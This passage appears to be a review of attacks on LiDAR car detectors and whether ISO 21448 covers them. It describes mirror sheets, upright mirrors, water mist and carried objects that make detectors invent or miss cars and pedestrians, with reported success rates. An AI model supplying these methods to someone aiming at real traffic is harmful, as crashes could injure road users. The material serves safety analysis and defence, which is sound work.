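An attacker can also fool a detector with objects, without sending any signal to the sensor. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirrored sheet flat on the road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. The sheet reflected the laser pulses away from the LiDAR and left a gap in the points, like the shadow behind a solid object, and some detectors reported a car there.

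They trace the mistake to how KITTI was annotated. The annotators also had camera images, so they drew boxes around cars that had few or no LiDAR points. Of the 28,242 boxes drawn around cars, 332 contain no points, and about a tenth contain ten or fewer. A network trained on these examples can learn to treat a gap of the right shape as a car.

In simulation, PointPillars detected the false car in every frame when the sheet was 11 to 21 metres away. PointRCNN, which ignores empty space, never detected it. On a real road, with a stationary LiDAR, PointPillars detected the false car in all 50 frames at 10 metres and 98 per cent of them at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. These tests counted any box that scored above 0.1, so a higher threshold might have excluded some of the false cars.

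Kobayashi and colleagues also ran the attack on PointPillars networks trained on nuScenes and on the Lyft dataset, whose annotators labelled only objects with LiDAR points. It failed on both. When they applied a similar labelling rule to KITTI and retrained the network, the attack became much less effective. This is good evidence that the labels caused the weakness, because the type of network stayed the same.

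A manufacturer could therefore treat the weakness as a development mistake with a known remedy, like a script that wrongly shifts the annotated boxes. But developers label hidden cars deliberately, because the labels help a vehicle keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind another. Removing those labels to stop the attack might make the detector worse in ordinary traffic.

### Upright mirrors

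An upright mirror can make an object vanish or create a false one. If it reflects a pulse onto another surface, and the echo returns by the same route, the LiDAR assumes that the light travelled in a straight line. With $d_{LM}$ for the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and $d_{MS}$ for the distance from the mirror to the other surface, it records a point at

$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}.$$

If a mirror is 6 metres from the LiDAR and reflects the pulse onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR places a point 11 metres away, behind the mirror. Every component has worked as designed, but the point is in the wrong place. Mirrors are therefore an exception to the table's second row, because the first error is in the measurement, not the detector's output.

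In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues tested both uses in a closed car park. To hide an object, they put a mirror between a stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles they tried, and Autoware marked the spot as free road. They suggest that a camera could reveal the conflict. A camera might detect the mirror, but a mirror that hides the cone from the LiDAR would also largely hide it from a camera mounted nearby.

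They created a false object with an array of mirror tiles beside a turning. CenterPoint, the learned detector in their version of Autoware, classified the reflection as a vehicle with 65 per cent confidence, and with 74 per cent when they enlarged the array. With Autoware in control at 8 kilometres an hour, the car stopped for the reflection, either before the turn or partway through it, depending on the mirror's angle.

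Yahia and colleagues also simulated the attack in CARLA with a second car following behind. In all three mirror arrangements they report, the first car made an emergency stop and the second ran into it. The second car used a basic rule for keeping its distance, so these collisions are as much evidence about that rule as about the mirrors.

### Pedestrians carrying things

Li and colleagues tested whether pedestrians could evade LiDAR detectors by carrying certain objects. In the CARLA simulator, six detectors found 76 to 96 per cent of empty-handed pedestrians, but only 10 to 38 per cent of those carrying objects such as boxes and umbrellas. The objects change the person's outline, so the LiDAR points no longer resemble the pedestrians in the training data.

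Li and colleagues searched for the most effective combinations using a model that generates 3D shapes from text. Their program described a person with a verb, an object and a pose, then adjusted the description to lower the detector's confidence. For tests outside the simulator, they chose only from combinations of 13 real objects.

On a test field, a participant carrying these objects walked towards a stationary car with a 128-beam LiDAR. The attack success rate was 82 to 91 per cent, depending on the detector. It fell to between 72 and 83 per cent when the person walked across the car's path. Some of these successes may be ordinary misses, since in CARLA the same detectors had overlooked 4 to 24 per cent of pedestrians who carried no objects.

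Random descriptions hid the pedestrian in 71 per cent of cases on average, compared with 88 per cent for optimised ones. So most of the effect came from carrying awkward objects at all, which people do every day without intending an attack.

### From a wrong box to a dangerous manoeuvre

Most of these success rates are measured on single frames, so they don't show how the vehicle would react. Cao and colleagues began to test this by feeding their false obstacles into Apollo's simulator along with recorded drives. A moving car braked hard, and a car waiting at a red light did not move when the light turned green.

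In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) examined how different kinds of error affect automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. They altered the detector's output rather than simulating the attacks themselves. They removed real cars, added false ones, shifted distances or made detections flicker, then observed what the simulated vehicle did.

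Missed cars were the most dangerous errors. In motorway driving, when the car ahead disappeared from the output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Many of these collisions could have been avoided, because they happened after the car had reappeared. The software treated it as a new object and assessed the danger from scratch, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 17 metres in that time.

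False cars led to emergency braking in 42 per cent of motorway runs. In nearly three-quarters of these, the false car had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the vehicle alternated between braking and accelerating in about half the runs.

Errors in position did less harm. When the software overestimated distances by 20 per cent, braking began half a second late, and in 19 per cent of runs the vehicle came within a second of a collision. Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that how long an error lasts matters more than its spatial size. This is plausible, but the comparison depends on which errors they tested. A 50 per cent error in distance might have been worse than a brief disappearance.

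Their percentages also need some caution. In the runs without errors, emergency braking was supposed to begin when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. It began in 6 per cent of these runs, yet the shortest time to collision they report is 1.6 seconds. These figures are consistent only if the controller's estimates were well below the true values.

One remedy was to make the emergency brake wait until an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames, which cut false braking by 64 per cent. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, so the rule filters out brief errors with only a short delay in braking. It would not stop Shadow Hack, whose false car persisted in simulation over 10 metres of approach, or 0.7 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour. Driving more cautiously when detections became unstable reduced motorway collisions with vanishing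 cars from 27 to 9 per cent and made journeys 7 per cent longer.

Tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, can weaken or strengthen an attack. A tracker that keeps a car for a second after the detector loses it would bridge a gap of 0.4 seconds, but it would also keep a false car after the detector stopped reporting it. In the mirror tests, Autoware combined false points from several frames into its map of occupied space, which strengthened the false obstacle.

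Combining sensors involves a similar trade-off. Kobayashi and colleagues found that Shadow Hack still worked on a system with a camera and a LiDAR. But their system reported an object whenever either sensor detected one, so the camera could not cancel a false LiDAR detection. The same rule would help against an attack that hides a car from the LiDAR alone, because the camera would still detect it. If both sensors had to agree, the system would reject the false car, but an attacker could hide a real one by fooling either sensor. A majority vote among three sensors avoids both problems, provided that the attack affects only one of them.

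These experiments show that a false detection can make a real vehicle stop and a missed detection can make it crash, at least at walking pace and with open-source software. In the experiments at 60 kilometres an hour, people drove the cars.

None of the studies describes an attack on a car in public traffic. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to one, although their equipment was expensive and needed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. They add that commercial robotaxis may have their own protections. Before publishing, they warned companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars.

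## Natural disturbances and worst-case inputs

ISO 21448 deals with scenarios that a vehicle meets in use, so the case for applying it to an adversarial perturbation is much stronger if something similar could occur in traffic without an attacker.

### Six detectors and rising levels of disturbance

An optimised attack can succeed either because the detector is weak or because the attack is unusually strong. To separate the two, *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) uses perturbations that need neither gradients nor trial and error. They rely on a rule of thumb from earlier work on classifiers: an object's outermost points matter most because they define its outline.

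The perturbations were applied to every object that the detector had found in KITTI's validation frames. At each level, they shifted, added or removed a quarter or half as many points as the object had. The table gives the results for half.

| Level | Change to each object | mAP, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal |
| 1 | Shift random points in random directions | Little change |
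| 2 | Shift random points towards the centre | About 75% |
| 3 | Shift the outermost points towards the centre | Lower than at level 2 |
| 4 | Add or remove points at random | Lower than at level 3 |
| 5 | Add or remove points in the outer part | Below 50% |
| 6 | Any optimised attack | Not tested |

The six detectors were PointPillars, PointRCNN, SECOND, Part-A², PV-RCNN and VoxSeT. All of them withstood level 1 but no higher level. Even without a perturbation, they missed or misplaced 25 to 31 per cent of the cars in an average scene.

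Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari conclude that the detectors need better training before anyone adds complex defences. However, the scale of levels is less orderly than it appears in the table. With only a quarter of the points changed, PointPillars, PointRCNN and VoxSeT did better at level 5 than at level 4. The maximum shift also jumps from 1 per cent of the box's diagonal at level 1 (about 4.5 centimetres for a typical car) to the full distance to the box's centre at levels 2 and 3 (up to 2 metres). The detectors may have failed at level 2 because the shifts were larger rather than because they all pointed inwards.

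Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari think that all five tested levels could arise naturally, with varying confidence:

- Sensor errors, vibration and moving objects shift points, so they say that levels 1 to 3 cannot be ruled out.
- Fog and other cars' LiDARs add points.
- Heavy snow removes points at random, as at level 4, although it affects the whole scene and not just one object.
- A single obstruction, such as a passing leaf, could hide half a car, as at level 5.

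Their case is weakest for level 3. Vibration tends to move neighbouring points together, and a range error moves a point along its laser ray, so neither would pull in the outermost points of a car from several sides at once. The leaf example is more convincing, because something close to the sensor can easily block a large part of a distant car. In the scene they illustrate, however, Part-A² still detected a car with half of its points missing, but missed it when they added points at random.

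### A car behind mist

Mist and smoke occur in ordinary traffic, but Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) treated them as attacks in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They parked a car in an open factory building, 10 metres from a 32-beam LiDAR, and sprayed water mist in front of each of its four sides. They varied the water pressure and placed the mist 2 to 8 metres from the car, collecting more than 128,000 frames. They also recorded smoke for two to three minutes on each side.

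The front of the car returned 757 points in clear air and between 274 and 325 through the mist, a loss of 57 to 64 per cent that increased with pressure.

To test detectors on traffic scenes, they trained a generative network to produce short sequences of artificial mist and smoke that resembled the recordings. They attached these to cars in 3,000 frames each from KITTI and nuScenes. Where a mist point and a car point lay in the same laser direction, they kept only the nearer one, as a real sensor usually would. An attack succeeded if the detector found the car before the change but not after it. A detection required a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.7.

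| | Mist | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Six detectors on KITTI | 86–95% | 76–91% |
| Six detectors on nuScenes | 83–93% | 81–93% |

These rates depended on where the mist was. Mist covering both visible sides of the car hid 87 per cent of cars from a detector called TED, while mist covering only the front or rear hid 55 per cent. In a separate test with mist along one side, turning the mist by 40 degrees reduced the share of cars hidden from TED from 56 per cent to between 25 and 32 per cent. An attacker with a hose can choose the most effective arrangement, which spray from a passing lorry would match only by chance. Even the least favourable angle hid a quarter of the cars, so the weakness doesn't depend on careful aim.

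The rates come from recorded scans with artificial mist added, and some of the cars counted as "hidden" may have been detected but with a misplaced box. Zheng and colleagues also trained one detector on misty scans and concluded that this made it more robust. They tested it only on clear scans, where its accuracy hardly changed, so the test doesn't support their conclusion.

Mist is the easiest case for ISO 21448 because manufacturers already have to handle spray from wet roads, and droplets produced by an attacker would hide a car in the same way. Most perturbations in the attack literature are much more specific than mist.

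### Why random and worst-case changes differ

A linear classifier shows why a specific change can be so much smaller than a random one. It computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ from an input with $d$ coordinates, and its answer changes where the score is zero. From an input $x_0$, the shortest path to that boundary runs parallel to $w$ and has length

$$r = \frac{|f(x_0)|}{\|w\|}.$$

A path at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ has to be longer, because only part of the movement changes the score. Its length is $r/|\cos\theta|$. If the direction is random, it has no preference for any of the $d$ dimensions, so $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$ and $|\cos\theta|$ is typically around $1/\sqrt d$. The distance is then roughly

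$$r_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{d}\; r.$$

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved precise bounds for this relationship in *Robustness of classifiers*. An object of 500 points has 1,500 coordinates, which gives a factor of about 39. If the worst-case change has a total length of 10 centimetres and is spread evenly over the points, each point moves 4.5 millimetres. A random change would typically need to move each point by about 17 centimetres to have the same effect.

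This comparison is about typical random changes, but safety also depends on rare ones. Suppose that every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the component of the noise parallel to $w$ affects the score, and that component also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many coordinates there are. The probability of crossing the boundary is therefore

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

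where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To simulate range errors and a shaking car, Zhang and colleagues used noise of 6 centimetres per coordinate. With $r$ at 10 centimetres, noise of that size would change the linear classifier's answer in about 5 per cent of frames. With noise of 2 centimetres, it would do so in about 3 frames out of 10 million. So the factor of 39 alone can't tell an engineer whether an accidental failure is likely. That depends on how the worst-case distance compares with the noise in each coordinate.

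Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the same formula also works in reverse for image classifiers. If a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs makes errors in 1 per cent of images with noise of 0.1 per input, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy image is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. They measured both quantities for several neural networks and found that most results were close to the linear prediction. On this evidence, one should expect any classifier that sometimes fails in random noise to have nearby adversarial examples.

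### How far this applies to LiDAR detectors

For a neural network, the proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires the boundary to be smooth and nearly flat. They tested its prediction on image classifiers by letting an attacker choose the best change within $m$ random directions. That change should need to be $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the worst-case one. The measured distances averaged within 10 per cent of the prediction, even when $m$ was only 1 per cent of $d$. An attacker with partial control is therefore still dangerous. With 15 random directions out of a car's 1,500, the change would have to be 10 times as large as the worst-case one, compared with 39 times for a single random direction.

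The theory fits detectors less well. The network's input changes abruptly when a point crosses from one pillar or voxel into the next, so the boundary isn't smooth. Natural disturbances also aren't independent for each coordinate. Range errors act only along the laser rays, so 500 points can vary in only 500 directions, which reduces the factor to about 22.

Experiments on detectors still show a large gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen point shifts. The random shifts in Hi-ALPS, at most about 4.5 centimetres for a car, hardly affected PointPillars. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, chosen shifts of up to 5 centimetres cut its mAP to 33 per cent of normal. The comparison is rough, because Hi-ALPS shifted at most half of each object's points, while Zhang and colleagues could shift every point in the scan.

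The most damaging shifts are also easy to disrupt. At the 10-centimetre limit, Zhang and colleagues raised PointPillars' mAP from 7 to 60 per cent of normal by rotating the attacked point cloud by 22.5 degrees before running the detector. Enlarging the cloud by 2.5 per cent raised mAP to 52 per cent of normal. Shifts calculated for the other seven detectors left PointPillars with 80 to 95 per cent of its normal mAP. Sensor noise seems unlikely to often reproduce a pattern that depends so closely on one network and one orientation. However, an attacker who knows about the rotation can calculate new shifts, which reduced mAP to 8 per cent of normal.

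A detector's robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of its robustness to the other. PointRCNN was among the most robust detectors in Hi-ALPS from level 2 upwards, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, chosen shifts cut its mAP to 14 per cent of normal, a worse result than any other detector's except PointPillars'.

### Removing points

The $\sqrt d$ argument doesn't apply directly to attacks that remove points. A point is either present or absent, so the relevant measure is the share of possible sets of points whose removal hides the car. That share can be large. In the toy detector, half of all sets of five points hid the car when removed.

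The effect of removing points also depends less on the particular detector. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 2 per cent of points most important to PointPillars, its mAP fell to 65 per cent of normal. Removing points chosen for the other detectors reduced it to between 49 and 68 per cent, and most of these sets lowered it at least as much as the set chosen for PointPillars. Rotating the cloud made no useful difference. These detectors seem to rely on many of the same points, so a natural obstruction wouldn't have to block points specific to one network to impair detection.

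Natural obstructions also tend to remove neighbouring points together. If hiding a car requires disturbing ten particular frustums out of 50, a random choice of ten would almost never find them, because there are about 10 billion possible choices. But if the ten are adjacent, a pole or a patch of dirt of the right width has only 41 possible positions, and one of them hides the car. In tests by You and colleagues, choosing the frustums reduced the number needed only from 50 to 30. This is a much smaller advantage than a factor of 39, although the two figures measure different things.

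### A weakness or an improbable input

On one reading, an adversarial example reveals a performance insufficiency that exists regardless of who triggers it. The detector's failure to account for occlusion, for example, existed before anyone exploited it. Chandorkar and colleagues similarly attribute the vulnerability of the detectors they tested to training, which they think leads networks to memorise particular shapes and point densities. If so, unusual objects that nobody designed as attacks should also cause failures, and Li and colleagues found that randomly chosen carried objects did hide most pedestrians. An attack would then be an efficient way to find weaknesses that road tests might take years to expose.

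The results of Ford and colleagues also support this reading. Training on noisy images made their classifiers more robust to adversarial changes, and adversarial training made them more robust to noise. But training that helps with one doesn't always help much with the other. Zhang and colleagues tried a training method that earlier researchers had shown to help detectors with corrupted data. Under the strongest shifting attack, it raised PointPillars' mAP only from 7 to 10 per cent of normal.

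The opposing view is that many adversarial examples are so unlikely to occur naturally that they add almost nothing to the risk of an accident. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task in which they could tell which images belonged to the natural data. When they allowed only adversarial examples that belonged to that data, adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent. The remaining errors resembled the network's ordinary mistakes on difficult images. The set of natural LiDAR scans would be much harder to define, so the 90 per cent reduction may not hold for traffic.

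Ordinary software has similar faults that almost never matter. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, cite an older study of conventional programs in which about a third of the bugs would each take about 5,000 years of normal use to appear. They argue that developers with a limited budget should look for the failures that users are likely to encounter.

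A perturbation can expose a real weakness and still have a negligible effect on accidents. The evidence favours treating weaknesses to mist and awkward carried objects as ordinary safety problems. It also suggests that shifts calculated to fool PointPillars alone would hardly ever occur by chance. Sparse removal lies between these cases, and nobody can tell which it is closer to by inspecting the attack.

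### Measuring the natural rate

What would decide the matter for a given perturbation is how often ordinary driving produces the same failure. Let $n$ be the number of stopped cars that a vehicle approaches per hour, $q$ the probability that a natural disturbance of the relevant kind affects an approach, and $\Delta$ the resulting increase in the probability that the detector misses the car for dangerously long. The perturbation's contribution to accidental risk is then

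$$\lambda = n\,q\,\Delta$$

dangerous misses per hour. Take ten approaches an hour and a $\Delta$ of one half, in a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, there would be 200,000 dangerous misses a year. If $q$ is 1 in a trillion, there would be one every 500 years. The detector has the same weakness in both cases, but only in the first would it matter without an attacker.

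The difficult part is deciding what counts as the same kind of disturbance. The exact points in an attacker's file will never recur, so a definition that requires them would always make $q$ practically zero. A definition as broad as "some points are missing" would include harmless cases and make $\Delta$ small. Engineers would have to vary the perturbation until they knew which features caused the miss. They might find that the detector fails whenever something hides the car's nearest corner, and could then look for hidden corners in recordings of real traffic.

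They also need to know how long the disturbance lasts. If noise has an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding a car in each frame, it will hide the car in four given consecutive frames about six times in a million. Dirt on the sensor's window can hide the same part of the view for an entire journey.

Rare disturbances require a lot of data, by the same arithmetic as validation targets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is below 1 in 10,000, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 independent approaches without any instances. Zhao and colleagues propose concentrating the test budget on inputs that are both likely in operation and, according to the gradient, close to causing an error. Their paper is a research plan, with no results yet. They limit the method to natural perturbations because an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

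## Whether a deliberate perturbation can be a triggering condition

ISO 21448 limits both the weaknesses and the causes it covers. Spray from a passing lorry is a triggering condition if it hides a stopped car from the detector, but mist that someone sprays on purpose may not be, even if the detector fails in the same way. Whether the deliberate mist counts depends on a few clauses of the 2022 text that are not fully consistent with each other.

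### What the 2022 edition excludes

Two of the exclusions in the standard's scope clause could cover an attacker. One is "cybersecurity threats", a term that is not in the standard's list of definitions. The other is "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls *feature abuse*.

Intent also appears in the definition of *misuse*, which is use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car then ignores a stop sign. ISO treats this misuse as a potential triggering condition because it leads directly to hazardous behaviour. However, a note to the definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and "use of the system with the intention to cause harm". An attack therefore cannot qualify as misuse, but it might still be a triggering condition, since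 spray is one without being misuse.

The standard's introduction contains a table that matches causes of hazardous events to standards. Four of its rows matter here:

| Cause of hazardous events | Standards |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
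| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and standards on electrical disturbances |

A crafted object beside the stopped car fits at least three of these rows, because it is part of the surroundings, exploits a weakness of the detector, and is an attack. ISO does not say whether an event can belong in several rows, or which row takes precedence. ISO presents the table as an illustration, so the scope clause should carry more weight.

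The definition of a triggering condition refers to scenarios but does not mention intent. Scenarios include actions, which ISO defines as single acts or behaviours by any actor, whether a person, an object or another system. These definitions do not exclude an actor who intends harm.

### How the exclusions grew

The exclusions were narrower in the preliminary version from ISO (2019) and broadened in the draft that ISO (2021) circulated for a vote.

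| Version | Feature abuse | Security exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, preliminary | Intentional alteration of the system's operation | In the introduction only |
| 2021, draft | An intentional action that clearly violates the intended use | Attacks exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities |
| 2022, published | Deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use | Cybersecurity threats |

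Placing a box beside a parked car would not have been feature abuse under the 2019 wording, because it altered nothing in the system, but it might be under the wording used since 2021. The note on misuse was similarly broadened. In 2019 it excluded only deliberate alterations, and it later excluded actions intended to cause harm as well.

As an example of feature abuse, the 2021 draft described a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The example suggests that the committee was thinking more about users who defeat a safeguard than about strangers at the roadside, though the 2022 scope clause omits it.

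Both earlier versions state that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour "that needs to be addressed", but the committee excluded attacks to leave them to another standard. A second edition may not settle the matter, because its registered scope, which ISO entered in its work programme in October 2025, repeats the exclusion of feature abuse.

### Excluding attacks by intent

On the strictest reading, intent alone puts a perturbation outside ISO 21448. The argument has two premises:

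1. ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats or feature abuse.
2. A person who deliberately makes a detector miss a car poses a cybersecurity threat, commits feature abuse, or both.

It follows that no deliberate perturbation can be a triggering condition for the purposes of the standard.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give a general defence of sorting risks by intent, although they do not discuss ISO 21448. They define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience to intentional attacks. To explain why the difference matters, they compare two ways of protecting a message $m$. If the only danger is random noise, the sender can attach a checksum, $\mathrm{CRC}(m)$, which the receiver recalculates. An attacker could corrupt the message in the same way as noise, but could also attach a new checksum, because anyone can calculate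 one. The sender then needs a message authentication code, $\mathrm{MAC}(m,k)$, which depends on a secret key $k$.

The comparison suits the roadside laser, since pulse fingerprinting helps the LiDAR recognise its own echoes, which is a weak form of authentication. It suits the crafted object less well. That object reflects the LiDAR's own pulses, so every echo would pass an authentication check and the detector would still miss the car. The remedies are a better detector or a second kind of sensor, which engineers would also use against spray.

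Other authors classify attacks the same way, with less argument. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) also distinguishes malicious attacks from unintended mishaps. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes adversarial attacks as a security limitation and not primarily a safety concern. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, discusses physical attacks on autonomous vehicles in a chapter on cybersecurity. These works show how attacks are customarily classified, but none interprets the text of ISO 21448.

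Whether a roadside object poses a cybersecurity threat is open to dispute. Someone who stands a box beside a car breaks into nothing and sends no data, so one could reserve the phrase "vehicle security vulnerabilities" for flaws such as an unprotected network port. Those who defend excluding such objects can cite ISO/SAE 21434, which defines cybersecurity as a "condition in which assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios". The definition covers threats to a vehicle's functions, and detecting cars is one of those functions. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the standard this way in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They count a perception network's behaviour and outputs among the assets to protect, and a crafted object in the scene among the threat scenarios, which would make the box a cybersecurity threat.

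Feature abuse is a weaker ground for exclusion. A pedestrian with a mirror is not using the vehicle, so it is odd to say they violate its intended use. But ISO's table mentions misuse by "other road participants", so the committee evidently thought that people outside a vehicle could misuse it.

Critics may also object that nobody can tell intent from a point cloud. This does not matter much at the design stage, because engineers invent the scenarios they analyse and can specify who or what causes each perturbation. It matters more after the car is sold. If the car fails to detect another behind a cloud of mist, the recording may not show who or what produced the mist, so a manufacturer that set aside every suspected attack could discard evidence of a natural hazard.

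Even if both premises are true, they exclude only the attacker's act from the scope of ISO 21448. The detector's weakness remains in scope because ISO's table assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, with no exception for those that attackers exploit. Lin and colleagues also accept that attackers can exploit safety flaws, and that making a model more robust in general can improve both safety and security.

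### Including whatever triggers the weakness

The opposite position starts from the definition of a triggering condition:

1. A triggering condition is any specific condition of a scenario that initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.
2. A scenario includes the actions of people and objects, whatever the motive.
3. An attacker's object or laser pulse is such a condition, and activates the same insufficiency as a natural disturbance would.

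On this view, a deliberate perturbation is a triggering condition like any other.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's description of a triggering condition would allow deliberate perturbations, although they do not discuss attacks. They describe it as a combination of scenario conditions that makes an element's output hazardously wrong, without restricting the motive. The causal model in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* similarly includes occlusion as a possible cause of missed objects, and an object is equally occluded whether something blocks the view by accident or someone blocks it deliberately.

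In *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), working mainly at Mitsubishi Electric, come closest to treating attacks as triggering conditions in practice. They applied a process based on the preliminary version of ISO 21448 to sensor attacks, using the example of a car with automatic emergency braking, a radar, cameras and a LiDAR. They set five safety constraints, such as braking in time when an object is close ahead. They identified 21 ways the car's control actions could violate these constraints, and derived 15 hazard scenarios. They then linked the hazard scenarios to 11 types of sensor attack, including blinding the LiDAR, which produced 102 attack scenarios.

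They simulated one of these, in which an attacker jams the radar as a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles. At 25 kilometres an hour, the car hit the pedestrian when it used only the radar, but stopped in time when it also used the camera. They also compared two rules for confirming that an object is real. Requiring detections in two out of two sensing periods led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, although the car sometimes braked too early. An engineer could use the same comparison to choose a rule for accidental interference.

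Shimizu and colleagues show that the methods of ISO 21448 can handle attacks. Their study is not evidence that the standard covers attacks, because they say that the preliminary version leaves security out of scope.

A safety standard can cover attackers if its drafters choose to. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, as well as foreseeable misuse and abuse, and it lists "accidental and malicious physical acts" among the human contributions to risk. It requires a security plan and leaves out only the details of information security. ISO's committee chose a different scope.

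That decision is the main obstacle to inclusion. ISO gives its definitions "for the purposes of this document", and the scope clause determines what the document applies to. An attacker's object could therefore meet the definition of a triggering condition but fall outside the scope, in which case the standard would not require manufacturers to address it.

Including attacks would also make the risk harder to estimate, because attackers choose the time and place. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that malicious events change after deployment, as attackers' capabilities and technology change, so a rate measured before sale could soon be wrong. ISO allows qualitative acceptance criteria, which need no rate, but someone would still have to judge whether an attack was likely enough to matter. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the attack feasibility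 rating in ISO/SAE 21434.

### Identical point clouds

A thought experiment can test how much follows from the claim that the insufficiency is the same. Two cars with identical software approach a stopped car. The first drives into spray from a lorry, and someone at the roadside fires a laser at the second. By coincidence, both LiDARs record the same series of point clouds. This is very unlikely in practice, but the argument does not depend on its likelihood.

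Call the clouds $P_{\text{spray}}$ and $P_{\text{laser}}$. The detector $f$ receives nothing but the point cloud, so, leaving aside any random sampling,

$$P_{\text{spray}} = P_{\text{laser}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(P_{\text{spray}}) = f(P_{\text{laser}}).$$

If the detector misses the stopped car in spray, it also misses it under the laser, and neither car brakes. It would be strange to call the detector's weakness a functional insufficiency in one car but not in the other, so the experiment so far supports counting a deliberate perturbation as a triggering condition.

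But suppose a third car has a broken receiver circuit, and its LiDAR happens to record the same point clouds. The detector fails in the same way, yet the broken circuit is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers and the scope clause of ISO 21448 excludes. If identical point clouds always required the same classification, ISO 21448 would cover every hardware fault that gave the detector poor data. The standards classify causes, and in all three cars the cause comes before the point cloud. So although the experiment shows that the cars share a weakness, it does not show that they share a triggering condition.

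Retraining the detector on these point clouds could help all the cars. A self-test of the receiver would help only the car with the broken circuit, and pulse fingerprinting might help only the one under attack.

Even a shared remedy may protect against spray much better than against an attacker. Suppose that spray produces 100,000 equally likely patterns of points, and that the detector misses the car in 100 of them. Let $m(P)$ be 1 if the detector misses the car with pattern $P$, and 0 if it finds it. If each pattern occurs with probability $p(P)$, the risk from spray on each approach is an average,

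$$\sum_P p(P)\,m(P) = \frac{100}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

An attacker who can reproduce any of the patterns needs only one that works, so the relevant quantity is the maximum, $\max_P m(P) = 1$. If retraining fixes 99 of the 100 bad patterns, the risk from spray falls to 1 in 100,000, but the maximum is still 1. An attacker who finds the last bad pattern will succeed every time, although that pattern is now much harder to find. The retrained detector could meet an acceptance criterion under ISO 21448 while remaining open to attack, so the manufacturer needs to assess the attacker separately.

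### Dividing the weakness from the attack

The remaining position gives each standard part of the problem:

1. ISO 21448 distinguishes an insufficiency from the condition that activates it.
2. ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448 and attacks to ISO/SAE 21434.
3. A deliberate perturbation involves both an insufficiency and an attack.

The manufacturer should therefore analyse the detector's weakness under ISO 21448 and the attacker's act under ISO/SAE 21434.

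*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards by origin. It assigns malfunctions to ISO 26262, external threats to ISO/SAE 21434, and technical shortcomings and misuse to ISO 21448. Its examples of triggering conditions include heavy snow, which shortens a LiDAR's range, and heavy fog, which can look like an obstacle. Snow and fog also come from outside the vehicle, so "external threats" has to mean attacks. The paper does not say what to do when an attack exploits a technical shortcoming.

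Yan and Yin (2025) address that overlap in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. They write that research on adversarial examples usually counts as cybersecurity, but that work on SOTIF should take it into account during design, while the vehicle is driving and when it learns from new data. They propose using external threats to improve the system's internal safety. This supports dividing the problem, but they give no procedure for doing so.

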